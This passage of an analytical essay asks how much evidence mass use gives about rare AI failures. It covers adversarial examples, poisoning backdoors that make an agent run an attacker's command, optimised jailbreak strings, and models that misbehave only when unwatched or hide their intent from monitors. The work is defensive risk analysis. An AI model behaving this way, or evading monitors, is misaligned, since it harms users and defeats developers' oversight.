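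Suppose the bleach advice used to appear in one in 10 million conversations, and a successful fix would cut that rate to a tenth. The developer notices 5% of failures. Its testers would find the failure in 70% of models with a failed fix and 20% of models with a successful one, so if they find nothing, that gives 1.4 bits (0.98 nats) of evidence that the fix worked. The break-even volume is 0.98 ÷ (0.0000001 × 0.9 × 0.05), or about 218 million conversations. A service with 20 million conversations a day would reach it in 11 days, if dependence is negligible. A single detected failure in that time would shift the evidence by 3.3 bits towards a failed fix, enough for the record to favour that conclusion.

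## Failures that mass use does not reach

The break-even formula works only if the natural failure rate is above zero. It therefore applies to the bleach advice, which ordinary users sometimes encounter. Other failures are so unlikely in ordinary use that no service will ever record one, although an attacker can cause them at will. People who think optimised inputs are different in kind from ordinary ones can cite these failures. Defenders of mass use can reply that both sorts of failure usually have the same cause, so a model that rarely fails in ordinary use should also be hard to attack. Research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, gives some support to each side.

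### How far away the nearest error is

In the 2010s researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether these errors were related to the mistakes that classifiers make on grainy pictures. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier got wrong.

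Imagine the boundary between right and wrong answers as a flat wall at distance *d* from the original picture. Noise pushes the picture in every direction at once, but only the push towards the wall matters. That push also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so it crosses the wall with probability μ = Φ(−*d*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below *x*. Solving for the distance gives

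*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1σ |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.8σ |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.0σ |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 7.0σ |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion makes random failures 10 million times rarer but moves the nearest error only 2.6 times as far away. Moving it to 12σ would take an error rate of about 2 in 10³³. More testing also raises the lower bound on this distance slowly. By the rule of three, 1,000 noisy copies without an error imply that the nearest error is at least 2.7σ away, and a billion imply that it is at least 5.8σ away.

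An attacker can cause an error with a much smaller change than random noise typically makes, because the attacker can move the picture straight toward the nearest error. In an example from Ford and colleagues, the noise has a σ of 0.1 and the picture has 3,072 pixel values. If 1% of noisy copies cause errors, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. With an error rate of one in a billion, the nearest error would still be only 0.6 away.

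Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, but most of those that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the prediction. In one test, a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search program found one at 0.189. But when the program could accept any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. So the failure rate for one kind of error can be a poor guide to how close another kind is.

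A theorem in geometry extends part of this result to boundaries of any shape. For a given error rate μ, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, and the errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already found a similar limit for a simple artificial dataset.

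This supports the view that natural and adversarial failures share a cause. Ford and colleagues also found that training against attacks usually reduced errors in noise, and that several defences known to fail against attackers did not reduce errors in noise either. However, one classifier of handwritten digits became harder to attack without getting better in noise. Still, a classifier that often fails in noise is almost certainly open to attack. Rare failure in noise is only weak evidence that a classifier is safe from attack, because an attacker may need to move an input only 2.6 times as far even when the error rate is one in a billion.

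*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict the link with noise. Small attacks fooled two well-known classifiers on 94% to 97% of the photographs tested. Random changes, 2,000 for each vulnerable photograph and up to ten times as large as the smallest attack, caused even one error in only 1.4% to 2.5% of the photographs.

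The two results mostly fit together because the studies used noise of different sizes. These photographs have about 150,000 pixel values, so noise strong enough to cause 1% errors at a flat boundary would typically move a photograph about 167 times as far as the smallest attack does. At ten times as far, the formula predicts practically no errors. The few that occurred suggest that the boundaries curve, or that the search for attacks missed some nearer errors. Sutton and colleagues prove that near a flat boundary the number of random tries needed to find an error grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. They disagree with Ford and colleagues about training on noisy pictures as a remedy. It made Ford's classifiers moderately harder to attack, but Sutton's gained little and lost a lot of accuracy.

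### From pictures to text

It isn't clear that any of this applies to language models, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, and users don't send random variations of one request. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) separately defines how well a model resists the worst permitted attack and how little its output changes when its input changes slightly, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

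The nearest equivalent for text is in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which studies safety detectors, models that flag harmful requests. The detector reads many copies of a request, each with some of its *tokens* (words or pieces of words) replaced at random, and the developer averages the verdicts. A request that differs by only a token or two would produce mostly the same copies, so its average must be similar. If the detector flags nearly all the copies, the developer can prove that changing one or two tokens would not get the request through.

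Good average behaviour therefore guarantees something about the worst case here, but only for changes smaller than rewriting a sentence. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered changes to about two tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, it covered about six when the attacker could change only a block of text at the end.

Ordinary traffic doesn't provide even this guarantee, because the calculation depends on knowing exactly how the random copies were made. Even with a billion conversations, a developer doesn't know exactly how users arrived at their wording. I therefore take the lesson from pictures as a warning about language models, not as a way to calculate how safe they are.

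### Inputs that nobody sends by chance

Some inputs will almost never occur in ordinary use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Even if 10²⁴ of them broke a model, a random string would have a one in 10⁷⁶ chance of doing so. At 4.4 billion messages a day, ChatGPT's users would send only about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages in a century. But a program that can measure partial progress can improve a string one position at a time, and trying every token in every position takes 2 million attempts. Chen and colleagues found that an automated search with full access to the model defeated nearly all the non-random defences they tested.

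Defenders of mass use can cite the findings of Bullwinkel and colleagues to argue that attackers seldom bother with such strings. This is a fair point about present attackers, who have easier options, but it is less reassuring once a model's developer has fixed the easy failures. A program also has to find the string only once. If someone then posts it, copying can make it common overnight, with no warning in the earlier record.

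A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker chose in advance, and then it does what the attacker wants. The attacker can create a backdoor by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This held even though the largest models learnt from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

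Those models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, so the usual tests could miss the backdoor. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent issues an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived all the later stages of training, which used only clean data. They tried two kinds of trigger on models with up to 4 billion parameters:

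- **A rare string**, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. In the largest model, 10.5% of prompts with this trigger produced the command at least once in 32 tries.
- **Ordinary-looking text** that occurs naturally only at one target. The figure for this trigger was 92.7%, and the attacker doesn't need to insert anything after release.

On ordinary prompts, the models with backdoors produced the command in 0.0% of samples, and their scores on ability tests showed no sign of a problem. These models are small by current standards, but the attack worked better on larger ones.

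An ordinary-looking trigger is especially hard to rule out from past use. Suppose it occurs only in the files of a hospital that is not yet a customer. A billion clean tasks from everyone else would not test it, but once the hospital signs up, thousands of its tasks a day may contain it. The hospital's staff would be sending natural inputs by any reasonable definition, because the attacker did the optimising before the model was released.

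Mass use may still expose some backdoors, because a backdoor can activate without its trigger. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from some of their test tasks, the models still produced the planted command in up to 0.06% of samples. At that rate, a billion similar tasks would contain 600,000 failures. The 0.0% reported for ordinary prompts is rounded, so a billion of those could still contain almost 500,000. Mass use could therefore reveal a backdoor that a laboratory test had missed, provided that somebody recognised the strange command as more than an ordinary mistake. An attacker who expects this has a reason to choose a trigger that makes such failures rarer.

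### Situations that past use does not contain

Past conversations also don't test failures that only become possible with a new tool. An assistant that can't transfer money can't send it to the wrong account, so its past conversations include no trials of that failure. With *n* at zero, the rule of three gives no upper bound on the failure rate, and collecting more of the same conversations doesn't help. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that replays would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

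Past use may still reveal habits that carry over to new tasks. A model that ignores instructions when it edits a document might also ignore them when it controls a bank account. But replays of old chats predicted agentic failures poorly, and ignoring instructions may be disastrous with a bank account even if it does little harm in a document.

The gap also closes quickly once people start using the tool. With a million transfers a day and perfect detection, one day without failures would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. That may be good enough for common, reversible mistakes. But the first users bear the risk while the developer collects this evidence, and attackers may ignore the assistant until it can move money.

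### Models that misbehave only under rare conditions

A backdoor is an example of *conditional misbehaviour*, where a model behaves well in ordinary use and badly under a rare condition that it can recognise. The condition could also be a date, a task that gives the model real power, or signs that nobody is watching. In principle, a model could learn such behaviour without an attacker. The experiments with planted triggers show that training can produce it and that clean training may not remove it, but they are not evidence that it arises without being planted.

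Suppose a model misbehaves only under a certain condition. Let *c* be the share of conversations in which the condition holds, and *q* the chance that the model then misbehaves. The failure rate in ordinary use is *cq*, so *N* conversations without a failure limit *q* to about 3/(*Nc*). If the condition holds once in a million conversations, a billion conversations without a failure limit *q* to about 0.3%. If it holds once in a billion, the formula gives a limit of 3, which tells us nothing about *q* because a probability can't exceed 1.

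The next table compares a model that always misbehaves under the condition with one that never does, assuming perfect detection and no misbehavior observed in a billion independent conversations.

| How often the condition holds | Chance of a clean record if the model always misbehaves then | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | practically zero | over 1,000 bits |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% | 14 bits |
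| 1 in 1 billion | 37% | 1.4 bits |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 0.14 bits |
| Never | 100% | none |

A developer who knows which condition triggers a failure can count how often that condition occurred and find the right row. If the condition is unknown, the developer can't tell whether a clean record is overwhelming evidence or no evidence at all.

Mass use provides good evidence against one kind of conditional misbehaviour, in which a model detects artificial tests and behaves well only in them. Ordinary conversations would soon expose such a model. But if a model misbehaved only under a condition too rare to arise in the tests or the first billion conversations, neither would reveal the problem.

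Such failures may also be harder to notice when they occur. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on a model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. The failures that matter most could then be detected least often.

Testers can try to create the conditions themselves, by changing the date or giving the model apparent control of something valuable. A thousand tests can supply more examples of a condition than years of traffic. But the testers have to guess which condition causes the failure, and their simulation has to be realistic enough that the model behaves as it would in the real situation.

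### When the first failure is the loss

It takes 3/*p* conversations without a failure to show from ordinary use that a failure rate is below *p*. If the true rate equals *p*, that many conversations will contain three failures on average, whether *p* is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. A developer might accept three instances of bad bleach advice in order to learn how common it is. But if a failure helps someone carry out a mass poisoning, the first instance may already be the harm the developer wanted to prevent.

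The harm may also come long after the conversation. Somebody might use dangerous instructions a year after an AI system wrote them, and until then the developer could count the conversation as a success.

Developers usually address this by releasing a model in stages and monitoring it. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and the developer notices 1% of its occurrences and takes a week to fix the problem after noticing one.

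| | Full release, 1 billion conversations a day | First stage, 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 100 | 1 |
| Average failures up to the first one noticed | 100 | 100 |
| Average wait for that | 1 day | 100 days |
| Further failures during the week's repair | 700 | 7 |

The staged release cuts the average total from 800 failures to 107. All of the reduction comes from the repair period, because the number of failures before anyone notices depends on the detection rate and not on the size of the stage. If the first stage lasts only 30 days, there is a 74% chance that it ends before anyone notices a failure, and the developer then expands the release.

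Staged release works less well against the failures in this section. A small group of early users may not include a hospital whose files trigger the failure, and an attacker can wait for the full release. Staged release also limits the number of failures but not their severity. If a single conversation can cause a catastrophe, cutting traffic a hundredfold makes one a hundred times less likely per day, but the developer still learns of the danger only when the catastrophe happens.

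Monitoring helps more when it can stop an action before it takes effect. If a monitor blocks 99% of harmful actions, the first one has only a 1% chance of getting through, and the developer will probably learn from a near miss. That calculation holds for accidents, but an attacker can look for an input that fools both the model and the monitor. Chen and colleagues could prove guarantees for safety detectors only when a few tokens were changed.

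A red team can also observe a failure without the loss it would cause in real use, as long as the test environment contains the failure. The Medicare breach is a reason to check that it does.

The remaining option is to estimate the risk before any failure occurs, as Jones and colleagues did with near misses. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break one very rare event into a series of more common steps, each from one level to the next. If a model's internal activity has a one-in-ten chance of making each step, and the failure is six levels up, the probability of failure is one in a million. A program can estimate the probability of each step from a modest sample. It keeps the cases that reach one level and generates variations of them to find cases that reach the next.

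The researchers tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method often did best when overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates mattered much more, as they would for a catastrophe. So far the experiments cover only transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two or four layers, and the rare event was the model's choice of one particular token. The estimates also apply only to a specified mix of inputs, so an attacker who changes the mix can make the event common.
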